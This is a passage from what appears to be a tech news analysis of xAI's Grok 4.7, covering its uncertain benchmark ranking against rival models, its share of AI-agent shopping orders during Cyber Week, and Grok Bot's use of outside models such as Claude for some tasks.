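
Its exact rank is harder to establish. The last Grok model with a clear rank on the overall Intelligence Index was Grok 4.6, in August. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by the time Grok 4.7 came out, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* also shows that the Coding Agent Index no longer includes DeepSWE and now uses a much harder version of Terminal-Bench, so Grok 4.5's July score of 76 doesn't show where Grok would rank on it today. Grok 4.7 was close to its rivals in September, so it is probably still competitive but further from the top than Grok 4.6 was in August.

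Voss reports one sign of commercial success outside coding. According to data from Forter, a company that helps online shops detect fraud, Grok agents placed 20 percent of the orders made by AI agents during Cyber Week, the sales period around Black Friday. That is a large share for a chatbot that was losing app users in the spring, but it is hard to tell how much business this was without the total number of orders.

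SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work in Grok Bot, its system for conversation and office work, which can split a job among several agents. Theo had found Grok 4.5 weak at this kind of delegation. But in October Musk said that Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 and other outside models for some tasks. Many AI products choose between models this way, which can save money and improve results. It also means that Musk still considered a rival's model the better choice for part of the work, six months after some of xAI's own staff were reported to prefer Claude for coding.
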